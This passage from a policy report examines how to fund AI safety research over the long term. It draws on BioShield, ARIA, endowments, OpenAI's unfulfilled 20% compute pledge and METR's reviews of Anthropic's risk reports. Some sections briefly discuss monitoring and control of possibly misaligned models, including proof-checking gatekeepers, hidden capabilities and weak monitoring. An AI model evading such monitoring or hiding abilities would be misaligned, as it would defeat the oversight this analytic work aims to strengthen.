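| Late-stage development of the same kinds of product | $1,825m | 2009–2013 |
| Basic research on infectious disease and biodefence | $304m | 2010 |
| Pandemic flu preparedness | $137m | 2009 |

Congress took almost nothing from the account in the first five years, and only $25 million ever went to anything other than health emergencies. Too few products were ready to buy, so the department had been committing an average of $330 million a year instead of the $560 million Congress had planned. Moving money to earlier stages of development was probably sensible. It was also convenient for Congress, which could support that development for five years without finding new money.

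The account held up well when its first contract failed. In November 2004, the department agreed to pay a company called VaxGen $879 million for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine. VaxGen missed a milestone, and the department cancelled the contract in December 2006. The company kept about $2 million. Under a yearly budget, officials might have hesitated to cancel such a large contract for fear of losing the money.

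When the ten years ended, Congress went back to annual funding. It authorised up to $2.8 billion for the next five years, an average of $560 million a year, but provided only $255 million for 2014. Drug developers told the government that advance funding had helped them raise capital and persuade their own managers. The Congressional Research Service notes, however, that the Defense Department and NASA manage long, complicated purchases with annual funding. It also warns that the longer an advance appropriation lasts, the more likely a later Congress is to move the money. As a compromise, it suggests a term of more than one year but less than four.

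A three-year advance would fit the periods in the draft safety research law. The ministry could still move money between kinds of safety research if the law kept it within the field. Buying results in advance could work for a tool with a clear test, but a government can't order a theory of learning at a fixed price and quantity.

### A permanent fund that paid for other things

Congress created the Prevention and Public Health Fund in 2010 as part of the Affordable Care Act. Advocates had wanted money for preventing disease that would not depend on the yearly budget, and they got a permanent appropriation. The law provided $500 million in 2010, rising to $2 billion a year from 2015, with no end date and no need for another vote.

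Congress made the first cut less than two years later, in a tax law that reduced the fund from 2013 onwards (Congressional Research Service, *The ACA Prevention and Public Health Fund*, 2017). In December 2017 it took another $750 million to help pay for children's health insurance. Yeager's *Cuts to Prevention and Public Health Fund Puts CDC Programs at Risk* reported this as one of a series of pressures on public health budgets. The Congressional Research Service's *Prevention and Public Health Fund* (2024) counts five amendments by the end of 2023, most in the parts of laws that list savings to offset new spending.

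The fund was an easy target for this because its largest increases were always in the future. Delaying an increase due in 2022 closed no clinics right away but still counted as savings. Congress repeatedly postponed the fund's rise to $2 billion, and by 2023 the date had moved from 2015 to about 2030. The original law would have provided $23 billion between 2010 and 2023, but health agencies received $12.3 billion, or 53%.

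The executive also used the fund for its own purposes. In 2013 the health secretary spent $454 million, almost half of that year's money, on enrolling people in health insurance. The department argued, correctly, that insured people get more preventive care, but both supporters and opponents of the fund objected. Since 2014 Congress has specified how the money is divided each year. This stopped the executive from redirecting the money, but it also gave Congress back the yearly control that the fund was meant to remove.

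Even the money that arrived may have added little. Most of it went to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), whose share rose by $700 million between 2010 and 2016. Over the same period, Congress cut the agency's ordinary budget by $119 million and ended another $352 million of transfers, according to the CDC. Those losses equal about two-thirds of the gain. After inflation, the agency's core budget did not rise above its 2010 level in any year up to 2023. Congress might have cut the ordinary budget anyway, in which case the fund prevented a larger loss. But checking only whether the fund was intact would not have shown how the agency's total funding was changing.

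Programmes that moved onto the fund came to depend on it. By 2023 it paid for 61% of the CDC's immunisation programme and all of a block grant that states use for local health work. The administration's 2027 budget request would cut the fund's transfer to the agency from $949 million to zero, according to the CDC's budget table.

A protected fund for AI safety research needs a rule about total public spending on that research. If a ministry received £100 million from the fund and cut £100 million of its existing safety grants, the fund would look healthy but the research deficit would be the same. The spending target in the draft law partly guards against this because it covers all public spending on qualifying research. The fund's payments should also be equal from the start, because future finance ministers could easily cancel large increases promised for later years.

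### Five per cent for ethics

The Human Genome Project, an international effort to read the complete human genetic sequence, ran from 1990 to 2003 and cost the United States about $3 billion. In 1988 the biologist James Watson, who led the work at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), announced that part of the budget would pay for research on the project's ethical, legal and social implications. NIH first set aside about 3% and later 5%, which Congress made the legal minimum in 1993. The Department of Energy, the other main American funder, set aside about 3%.

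The Human Genome Project funded its ethics programme through a set-aside, a fixed share of a larger budget reserved for one purpose. The programme still exists. Its funding grew automatically with the genome budget, and the sums were too small to attract anyone looking for savings. The project's leaders also had a reason to defend it, because it reassured people who were nervous about genetics.

Opinions differ on what the programme produced. It created a field of research that had hardly existed, and its studies shaped how researchers obtain consent for genetic research and return results to participants. In the mid-1990s, its advisers helped develop recommendations against genetic discrimination by health insurers. Congress passed a broad law against such discrimination in 2008, thirteen years after the first bill. It is hard to say how much the law owed to the research and how much to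 patients' groups, who campaigned throughout.

The programme's weak point was influence over decisions. In 1992 a committee of the House of Representatives complained that the programme had no process for turning research into policy. Its advisory working group later disagreed with genome officials over independence and broke up. In 2014 members of the programme's staff credited it with a significant effect on research practice and policy, but said ethics researchers still found it difficult to work closely enough with genome scientists to be useful while keeping enough distance to criticise them.

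Safety researchers would face the same difficulty if an agency that mainly funds AI capabilities controlled their share, because they would be judging the work of colleagues who influenced their next grant. A 5% set-aside would also be too small. It would provide £30 million from the British AI package of roughly £600 million, which is 15% of the £200 million benchmark. A set-aside of a third would meet the benchmark, but would be large enough for everyone else in the field to resent.

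Agencies can also lose money set aside for them from other agencies' budgets. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality used to receive most of its money from a share of other health agencies' budgets. In 2015 Congress replaced this with an ordinary annual appropriation, according to a later edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Public Health Service Agencies*. In 2017 the agency had $417 million, $11 million less than in 2016.

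### Bonds that the voters approved

California used a ballot measure to protect stem cell research from politicians. In 2001, President Bush restricted federal funding for research on embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. California voters approved Proposition 71 in November 2004 with 59% of the vote. It let the state borrow $3 billion to fund stem cell research through a new institute, the California Institute for Regenerative Medicine. The measure amended the state constitution, and legislators could not change its other provisions for three years. After that, they needed a 70% vote in both houses.

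Opponents sued, and the state could not sell the bonds until 2007. The institute survived on a $150 million state loan and on notes that wealthy supporters bought. After that the money was secure, even when the financial crisis forced California to cut schools, universities and welfare. By 2020 the institute had nearly run out of money, and voters approved another $5.5 billion by 51% to 49%.

The protection outlasted much of the original reason for it. In 2006 and 2007 researchers learned to turn ordinary adult cells into cells that behave like embryonic ones, and in 2009 President Obama lifted the federal restrictions. The institute stayed open and moved towards other cell and gene therapies and clinical trials. Some of the trials had very good results, including one for children born without a working immune system. But by 2020 none of the stem cell treatments it had funded had won approval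 for general use, although the 2004 campaign had led many voters to expect cures.

The institute's governing board included leaders of universities and hospitals that received its grants, which made it harder to judge whether the work was still worth funding. The Institute of Medicine, a national advisory body, criticised the board's makeup in 2012, and board members from those institutions then stopped voting on individual grants.

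Borrowing also adds interest. The state's budget analysts estimated that taxpayers would repay about $7.8 billion for the $5.5 billion borrowed. That may be fair if the people who repay the debt also benefit from the research, as they should with AI safety. Bonds suit prevention, because voters tend to support it once they hear about it, and a ballot measure forces them to notice it. However, the campaign has to offer voters something, and campaigners for safety research would be tempted to exaggerate the danger or promise that scientists would solve it by a certain date.

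### When the money comes too fast

A funding increase can also cause harm if nobody plans for its end. Congress doubled the NIH budget from about $13.6 billion in 1998 to $27.1 billion in 2003, an average rise of 15% a year. Growth then almost stopped, and for most of the following decade inflation reduced what the budget could buy.

The effect on new grants follows from a simple rule. If an agency awards four-year grants and spends its whole budget, the money for new grants each year equals the increase in the budget plus the money from grants that are ending. The agency with £100 million a year and £25 million of new grants can illustrate what happens if its budget grows by 15% a year for five years and then stays level:

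| Year | Budget | Increase | Grants ending | New grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £100m | £0 | £25m | £25m |
| 1 | £115m | £15m | £25m | £40m |
| 2 | £132m | £17m | £25m | £42m |
| 3 | £152m | £20m | £25m | £45m |
| 4 | £175m | £23m | £25m | £48m |
| 5 | £201m | £26m | £40m | £66m |
| 6 | £201m | £0 | £42m | £42m |

New grants fall by 36% in year 6, though nobody has cut the budget.

Universities had built laboratories and hired scientists whose salaries depended on winning grants, and applications to the NIH nearly doubled between 1998 and 2006. The success rate for research project grants fell from about 32% in 2000 to about 20% in 2006. The economists Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen, who studied the doubling of the NIH budget, concluded that steadier growth would have served science better than a sudden rise followed by a sudden stop.

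Younger researchers fared worst. Among scientists holding the agency's main type of grant, the share aged 36 or younger fell from 18% in 1983 to 3% in 2010. Much of that decline came before the doubling, and longer training and the advantage of a track record also contributed to it, but five years of rapid growth did not reverse it.

AI safety research could easily repeat this. The field is so small that one country could double its funding with a single announcement after an alarming incident. Universities would then recruit doctoral students who would graduate four or five years later, possibly as public attention faded. A government can lower the risk by announcing the funding level it intends to maintain after the increase, and by staggering awards so that the same number of grants end each year.

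### Britain's protected agency

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is Britain's attempt to fund risky research without constant political interference. It copies parts of DARPA, the American defence research agency. Scientists and engineers join for a limited time as programme directors, choose a neglected problem and decide which teams to fund. Conservative ministers created the agency, and it opened in January 2023.

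The UK Parliament's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* (2022) gives ARIA its legal protection. Ministers can normally close a public body of this kind with little formality, but they cannot start to dissolve ARIA by regulation until ten years after the Act became law, in February 2032. Even then they must consult the agency and win a vote in both Houses. The Act also allows ARIA to give particular weight to research with a high risk of failure, so a failed project isn't by itself evidence of bad management. A minister can block the appointment of an executive board member only on grounds of national security.

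The Act protects the agency much better than its funding. Under the Act, the minister "may" make grants to ARIA and may attach conditions, including repayment. A minister who wanted to get rid of ARIA could therefore leave it legally intact and give it almost no money. The minister could also replace the chair and other outside board members on any grounds the minister considered appropriate. A new Act could abolish the agency at any time, though the government would have to defend that in Parliament.

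So far ministers have increased ARIA's funding. The agency started with £800 million for five years, according to ITPro's *What is the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA)?* The Labour government that took office in 2024 promised it at least £1 billion for the four years from 2026, the Campaign for Science and Engineering noted when the spending review came out. DSIT's more detailed plans total £1.22 billion, with £220 million in 2026–27, £300 million in each of the next two years and £400 million in 2029–30. ARIA was associated with one party and has survived a change of government, but the new government liked it, so no hostile minister has yet tested its protection.

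Parliament still approves ARIA's spending limit each year. The limit for 2025–26 was £183.9 million, and ARIA spent £152.3 million, up from £30.7 million the year before, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025—26* (2026). The agency does not try to spend up to the limit, because its directors expand, change or stop programmes as results come in. In most public bodies, an underspend of £31.7 million would invite a smaller budget, and officials would rush to avoid it, as the aid department did in 2013. When an MP asked why ARIA could carry money from one year to the next when another research institute could not, the science minister, Freeman (2023), in *Advanced Research and Invention Agency and Rosalind Franklin Institute*, replied that ARIA's ambitious purpose required "unique financial flexibility". But that flexibility is a matter of policy, and even the agreement setting out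 how ARIA and its department work together, DSIT's *ARIA Framework Agreement* (2023), conveys no legal powers.

ARIA's contracts may be the better protection. By March 2026 it had live research agreements worth £514 million, nearly as much as its planned budget for the next two years. A minister who halved the grant would force the agency to stop work at universities and companies across the country, many of which would complain to their MPs. ARIA can still end individual projects, so it does not have to keep paying for ones that fail.

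This freedom limits outside scrutiny. The National Audit Office checks ARIA's accounts and ministers present an annual report to Parliament, but Parliament exempted the agency from the Freedom of Information Act. The watchdog's right to data would therefore have to cover agencies like ARIA as well as ministries.

### How Safeguarded AI changed direction

One of ARIA's first programmes was about AI safety. ARIA's *Backed by £59m, this programme aims to develop the safety standards* sets out the original budget and the approach of the programme's director, David Dalrymple, known as davidad. He planned to build a "gatekeeper" around a powerful AI system. Engineers would describe the system's surroundings, such as a power grid, in mathematical terms and specify what must never happen, such as a blackout. The AI would have to prove that its proposed action kept the risk below an agreed level.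 A simple, trusted program would check the proof before allowing the action, so nobody would need to understand or trust the AI itself.

The programme had teams for the mathematics and tools, for applications, and for training AI systems to use the tools. ARIA intended to award one organisation an £18 million grant for the training work, but it cancelled the competition in November 2025, shortly before applications closed.

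In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains the pivot. The most advanced AI models had improved faster than he expected when he designed the programme, and he now thought they would soon have most of the necessary skills without a special project. He doubted that any applicant would win. He mentioned this to a colleague, Nora Ammann, and to the agency's chief technology officer, who asked why they didn't just stop. The chief executive agreed during a call.

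Ammann later took over the programme, and explains in *Safeguarded AI* that by May 2026 the £18 million had gone to the mathematical tools instead. The programme also changed because international agreement on using gatekeepers had become less likely. It now aims to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity, and will end in late 2027.

Few public funders could have dropped an £18 million commitment as fast as ARIA did. A fixed list of projects, or a separate budget line for training, would probably have kept the competition going after its director lost confidence in it. ARIA also published its reasons, so an inquiry can later compare the forecast with what happened.

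The same speed is a weakness if the forecast was wrong. Four people took the main decision in a few conversations, with no outside review mentioned in the interview. AI companies may well build models that write proofs, but they have less reason to build the surrounding system that ARIA wanted. If nobody builds that system, the cancelled grant will be a small example of a research deficit, and the people responsible may have left their jobs by then.

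The change also complicates any count of safety spending. The original programme was clearly AI safety research, because it tried to keep powerful systems within proven limits. Some of the new work still is, such as tools that help people check what AI systems produce. But a provably secure firewall protects other software from attackers, including those who use AI, and doesn't make any AI system easier to control. Under the draft law, ministers would have to decide how much of the £59 million still qualified. An agency free to follow the evidence can drift from the purpose that justified its funding, so the watchdog should reclassify its programmes after each major change.

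### How much an endowment would cost

An endowment is a sum of money that funds an activity through its investment returns or by being spent gradually. A government that gave one to independent trustees would no longer make a yearly funding decision. The cost depends on how long the money has to last.

To pay an amount C every year for ever, with a return of r a year after inflation, the fund must be big enough for the return alone to cover the payments:

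P = C / r

For £100 million a year and a 4% return, that is £100 million ÷ 0.04 = £2.5 billion. If the money only has to last n years, the trustees can spend the capital too, and the sum is smaller:

P = C × [1 − (1 + r)^(−n)] / r

Over 15 years at the same return, (1.04)^(−15) is 0.555, so the bracket is 0.445. Dividing by 0.04 gives 11.12, so the fund needs £1.11 billion. The first payment comes at the end of year 1, and the last one empties the fund at the end of year 15.

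| Return after inflation | £100m a year for ever | £100m a year for 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | £5.00bn | £1.28bn |
| 4% | £2.50bn | £1.11bn |

A permanent fund depends much more on investment returns than a 15-year fund does. If returns turn out to be 2% instead of 4%, a government needs twice as much capital to fund research permanently, but only 16% more to fund it for 15 years.

A government with £2.5 billion could also spend it all in 15 years, providing about £225 million a year, more than the one-third benchmark for Britain. The choice depends on when the research is most useful. If the worst risks from AI are likely to come within 15 years, a permanent fund would leave most of its money unspent until after they had passed. The models by Jones and Gan, in which early knowledge reduces every later danger, also support spending sooner. Researchers could not absorb £225 million a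 year immediately, but the trustees could build up to it gradually.

A permanent endowment makes more sense if AI remains dangerous for generations and the problems keep changing. It would suit a broad purpose, such as keeping AI systems under human control, better than a specific method. A 15-year fund can be narrower because it forces a new decision before the method is obsolete. Annual or three-year funding is better than either for the fastest-changing work, such as testing each new model, since this year's test may be useless next year.

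Finance ministries dislike endowments because the government has to pay for years of research at once, often with borrowed money. A ministry might offer to pay in instalments, but every instalment would then go through the yearly budget. A fund that stays inside government is also a visible target for cuts. After five years the 15-year fund would still hold about £811 million, and most of the money BioShield lost was lost in its second five years.

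Moving the capital outside government helps protect it. Nesta, a British innovation body that Parliament created in 1998, had an endowment of £250 million from the National Lottery. When ministers closed or merged many public bodies after 2010, including the Sustainable Development Commission, they turned Nesta into an independent charity with its endowment intact. It began by supporting inventors, scientists and artists, but now concentrates on young children, obesity and home heating. That may be a good use of the money, but neither the ministers who set Nesta up nor today's have any say in it. Trustees of a safety research endowment would need at least a written purpose that a court could enforce and regular outside reviews of what the research had achieved.

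### How the designs held up

The designs that gave politicians the least control over the money generally made the work hardest to stop or redirect. ARIA may be an exception, but it is less than four years old.

| Design and case | When later politicians wanted the money | When the work stopped being useful |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid growth on yearly budgets: NIH, 1998–2003 | No protection. The budget lost value after 2003 | Annual votes allowed changes, but universities had already expanded |
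| Advance appropriation: BioShield | Raided. Congress removed 41%, nearly all for related work | Officials cancelled a failing $879m contract |
| Permanent fund: Prevention and Public Health Fund | Raided. Agencies received 53% of the original sum | Congress could redirect it every year |
| Set-aside: genome ethics research | Resisted cuts | Research continued despite complaints that it rarely reached policy |
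| Voter-approved bonds: California's stem cell institute | Resisted cuts, even in a budget crisis | Money kept flowing after the main reason for it had gone, though to different therapies |
| Protected agency: ARIA | Not yet tested. Its budget has grown | Directors cancelled an £18m competition within weeks of its deadline |
| Endowment: Nesta | Resisted cuts and left government | Trustees moved the money to new purposes |

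## Holding AI companies to their research promises

Governments fund only part of AI safety research, and private companies control most of what researchers need to do it. The companies own most of the computing power that trains and runs the strongest AI models, employ many of the researchers who understand those models best, and can study a model before outsiders know it exists. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, covers models the company had not yet released.

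The sums are also much larger. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the campaigner Nathan Calvin's list of complaints about Anthropic, which includes deals for $500 billion of compute. Even spread over ten years, that is well over 100 times the £200 million a year that the one-third benchmark would require of the British government.

People leave companies just as ministers leave office. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, made the industry's best-known research promise in July 2023, and both of the people it put in charge of the work left the following May.

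### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In *Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI promised to spend "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) for AI much smarter than humans. OpenAI warned that its methods relied on humans supervising the AI, which would stop working once the AI was much smarter than its supervisors. A new team under Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then run it on large amounts of compute.

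The words "secured to date" fixed the amount at its July 2023 level, while the company's compute kept growing. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units by then, enough to use 25 a year, and that its total use then tripled every year. The pledge comes to 20 units, or 5 a year:

| Year | Compute used | Pledged compute | Pledge as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 5 | 20% |
| 2 | 75 | 5 | 6.7% |
| 3 | 225 | 5 | 2.2% |
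| 4 | 675 | 5 | 0.7% |
| Total | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |

OpenAI could have kept this version of the promise by giving alignment 2% of the compute it used over the four years. The tripling is hypothetical, but any rapid growth has a similar effect.

The team did not get even the first year's share. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team's work, who all said it never received close to the promised 20% of OpenAI's computing power. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and managers routinely rejected the team's requests for extra chips between budgets. One source said nobody had explained how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or 1–2% for three years with most of the compute in the fourth. A later *New Yorker* investigation put the team's share at 1–2%, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions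 for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*.

The team did publish a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source told Kahn that the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. Sutskever and Leike left in the same week of May 2024, and Leike wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind". OpenAI then closed the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Goldman (2024) reported that the company folded the team's work into broader research.

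OpenAI did not comment to Kahn on the pledge, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, replied publicly to Leike. In Kahn's account, they favoured testing models already in development over theoretical work on making future models safe. That choice is defensible, but it moved effort away from foundational research.

### Why nobody could enforce the pledge

Outsiders had no right to demand the compute, because a public announcement is not a contract. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers, and has done so over broken privacy promises. To act on the alignment pledge, it would probably have had to show that the pledge affected what customers bought.

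The board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI was the natural enforcer inside the company. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, with Sutskever voting in favour. The staff revolted, Altman returned, and Sutskever left the board. Five of Kahn's sources said that compute became harder to get after that, although one said the trouble dated from the team's beginning. Sutskever never returned to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its share of compute.

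Staff who knew about the shortfall also had reasons to keep quiet. Departing employees had to sign agreements not to criticise OpenAI, and the company could take back shares they had already earned if they broke the agreement. Altman said he had not known about that provision, that OpenAI had never used it, and that the company was changing the paperwork.

Even if a court had been willing to enforce OpenAI's 2023 promise of compute for alignment research, the wording would have made a breach hard to prove. The promise covered four years, ending in July 2027, so OpenAI could have argued in May 2024 that it still had three years to deliver. The announcement also said that many teams would contribute, which would let OpenAI count work elsewhere in the company. OpenAI's compute has grown so much since 2023 that its alignment work may by now have used the promised amount, but nobody outside the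 company can check.

Two of the people who could explain the decisions left OpenAI in September 2024. Bob McGrew was the vice president who told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati was the chief technology officer who took part in them. Nearly half of the staff working on the long-term safety of human-level AI had left by that August, according to Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024). Altman still runs the company but has no duty to account for the pledge.

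### Who can overrule the executives

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have since given some power to people who are supposed to put the public interest ahead of profit.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the company's board, and its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026, and Fortune described the structure that month in its report on the company's dual-class shares. A single share, held through a company of the seven co-founders, carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the election of those directors. The founders lose that control if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, but amendments can change it.

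Ordinary shareholders therefore cannot make Anthropic do more safety research, or cut it to raise profits. The trustees could replace directors who let the research shrink, if they found out. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that the trust can request an outside review of the company's risk report but had not done so for the August 2026 edition. If trustees see only what managers show them, they are in the same position as the British climate minister who saw the 95% total without the figures behind it.

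The OpenAI Foundation is a non-profit that appoints and can remove the directors of OpenAI's business. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the foundation received about 26% of the business. OpenAI also gave undertakings to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, including that a safety committee of the foundation can stop the release of a model and that directors must put the company's mission ahead of shareholders' interests when they decide safety questions. These undertakings are stronger than the 2023 pledge because OpenAI made them to public officials who can take it to court. However, they concern decisions about models, and none commits OpenAI to a specific amount of research.

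The foundation also promised $25 billion for health and "AI resilience", without a timetable. In March 2026 it said it expected to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. The resilience programme covers biosecurity as well as model safety, so only part of its money will go to AI safety research. Grants can pay university researchers, but they do not give anyone a right to use OpenAI's chips or unreleased models.

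### Commitments that companies can rewrite

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which safeguards the company must have before it builds or releases more capable models. Calvin complained that the third version dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility and listed costly decisions Anthropic had made for safety over the past year, such as strict safeguards against biological misuse. Both may be right, because a company can behave well on the whole and still be free to remove any commitment that becomes inconvenient.

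Voluntary agreements with governments have the same weakness. In September 2026, six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no legally binding rules, according to *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026).

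Amodei made further commitments on 30 November in a sequel to a September essay that called for slower AI development. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) summarises both essays. Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the main stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026) reports that the start moved from November to January. The company is also trying out a 14-day wait before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

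These promises are much easier to check than OpenAI's, because an evaluator inside the company can see when a training run starts. But their effect may be small. The AI Futures Project estimated in December that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The delay reduces the research deficit only if it gives safety researchers more time or chips, and checking that would require figures on how Anthropic used its compute in those weeks.

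Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also proposes legislation with five elements:

- Companies would have to assess the risks of their models.
- Outsiders would test the models and audit the companies.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies.
- A speed limit would apply to AI systems that help build their successors. A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model this way.
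- The government could pace the most advanced development, including by blocking risky training.

None of the five rules sets a minimum amount of safety research. They could still increase it indirectly, because a company that cannot show its model is safe would have a commercial reason to develop better tests. That incentive favours research that produces results before the next release. It does much less for foundational research, so these rules would work better alongside a requirement, suggested by the AI Futures Project, to devote a set percentage of compute to safety.

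Congress has not adopted any of this. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the reception outside Anthropic as chilly. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, though (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). Companies also try to shape the rules that would bind them. Anthropic shared a draft bill with Congress that would have overridden significant parts of state law, and Mowshowitz doubted that it was clearly better than passing nothing. Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the matter better.

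### What METR could see at Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, has checked Anthropic's own account of its risks several times. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR found that the February 2026 edition did not adequately support its conclusion that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research and development.

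The August edition runs to 186 pages, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*. One part argues that Anthropic's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims the company did not intend. It breaks the argument into separate claims, such as that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that Anthropic's monitoring would probably catch harmful behaviour. It also contains a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model.

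Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed one section of Anthropic's report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing. METR made minor changes in response to the company's comments without altering its conclusions.

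Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

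This is useful evidence of a research deficit, even though METR was not trying to measure one. If a model is safe because it can't do much damage, that safety disappears as the model improves, unless alignment and monitoring research catches up first. The review made this dependence on limited ability public before any harm occurred, which an inquiry in year 12 could not do. It did not show how much research Anthropic was doing on the weak points.

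Access improved in October. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team of six researchers access similar to an employee's, with company laptops and office space. Anthropic gave up its veto and may remove only information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified (terms quoted in Сизов, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, 2026). Anthropic compares the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators station in large banks.

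METR published two reports on 5 November after what it called a "high-access" assessment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In the second report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could remove any non-public information, although the terms it had announced were narrower. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the material could help competitors.

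More access to Anthropic improved what METR knew far more than what the public could check, though METR could at least describe the kinds of evidence that were missing. A bank inspector also keeps secrets, but works for a regulator that can fine the bank. METR can publish its opinion but cannot fine Anthropic, and it needs Anthropic's consent to have any access.

### What the disclosure laws require

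California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first American state law aimed at the developers of the most advanced models. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. In the European Union, companies can sign a code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act, its main AI law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code in 2025, and Meta refused.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
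|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | Developers of very large models with over $500m in revenue | Large developers, on similar terms | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk" |
| Safety plan | Published | Published | Sent to the EU's AI Office |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Report, with deadlines that depend on the harm |
| Safety research spending | No figure | No figure | No figure |
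| Compute for safety research | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| Safety research staff | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| Maximum penalty | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m for repeats | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |

None of the three requires a company to report what it spends on safety research, how much compute the research gets or how many people do it. The EU code comes closest. It requires signatories' boards to oversee whether the people responsible for managing severe risks have enough staff, money and compute, but signatories do not have to publish the amounts. Companies must also record the compute they used to train each model and give the figure to the AI Office on request, but that figure does not show how much compute safety research gets.

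SB 53 contains a provision that could make a research promise enforceable. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it, and California's attorney general can sue if it does not. If OpenAI had written its 20% pledge into such a framework, the attorney general might have had a case. The law also protects certain employees who report violations, which would have helped the staff who feared losing their shares. But a company can leave its research promises out of its framework, or change the framework and publish its reasons within 30 days. A fine of $1 million is also very small for a company that signs compute contracts worth billions.

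### A disclosure that would make promises checkable

Outside auditors need a clear claim to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that auditing is premature because companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. Claims about research effort are easier to standardise than claims about risk, because companies already track who uses their chips. OpenAI could not have set quarterly compute budgets without such records.

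A law could require the following from any developer of general-purpose AI models with more than $500 million in revenue, whatever the size of its training runs.

1. Each quarter, the company must publish the percentage of its compute that went to foundational safety research, other safety research, capability research, mixed work and customers. It gives the total in chip-hours only to the watchdog.
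2. It must publish the number of full-time staff in each category, and how many joined and left.
3. It must state how much compute its safety teams asked for and how much they received.
4. For every public promise about safety research, it must publish the amount in fixed units, a yearly schedule, the executive responsible and the amount delivered so far.
5. If it changes a promise or closes a safety team, it must publish its reasons within 30 days and say who has taken over the work.
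6. The chief executive and an outside director must sign each report. The penalty for a knowingly false one is a percentage of revenue.

Under Clause 4, OpenAI would have had to promise 20 of the invented units above by July 2027, at 5 a year, or publish another schedule that critics could attack at the start. Five units a year is 1.25 a quarter. If the team received 1–2% of the 6.25 units the company used each quarter, it got about 0.1. The first report, in autumn 2023, would have shown this gap while Sutskever, Leike, McGrew and Murati were all still at the company.

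Companies might respond by making no promises. Clauses 1 to 3 would still require them to publish figures that journalists, job applicants and legislators could compare with their rivals' figures.

Anthropic would probably object that compute information is commercially sensitive, which is the reason it gives for not publishing it now. Percentages reveal less than totals, and publishing them three months late would make them less useful to competitors. A sudden rise in capability research could still alert a rival that a new model is coming. Even so, the law should stop companies from removing the percentages from an evaluator's report, given how much Anthropic removed in November.

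### Relabelling work as safety research

Companies' strongest incentive under this scheme would be to classify more of their work as safety research. A company short of its target would be tempted to count any work that makes its models both safer and easier to sell.

The mixed category avoids arguments about every such case. Work that improves a product goes there unless the company wrote down a safety question before the work began and agreed to give the watchdog the answer. The law should set the list of what counts, as in the draft spending target, and changes should apply only to future periods.

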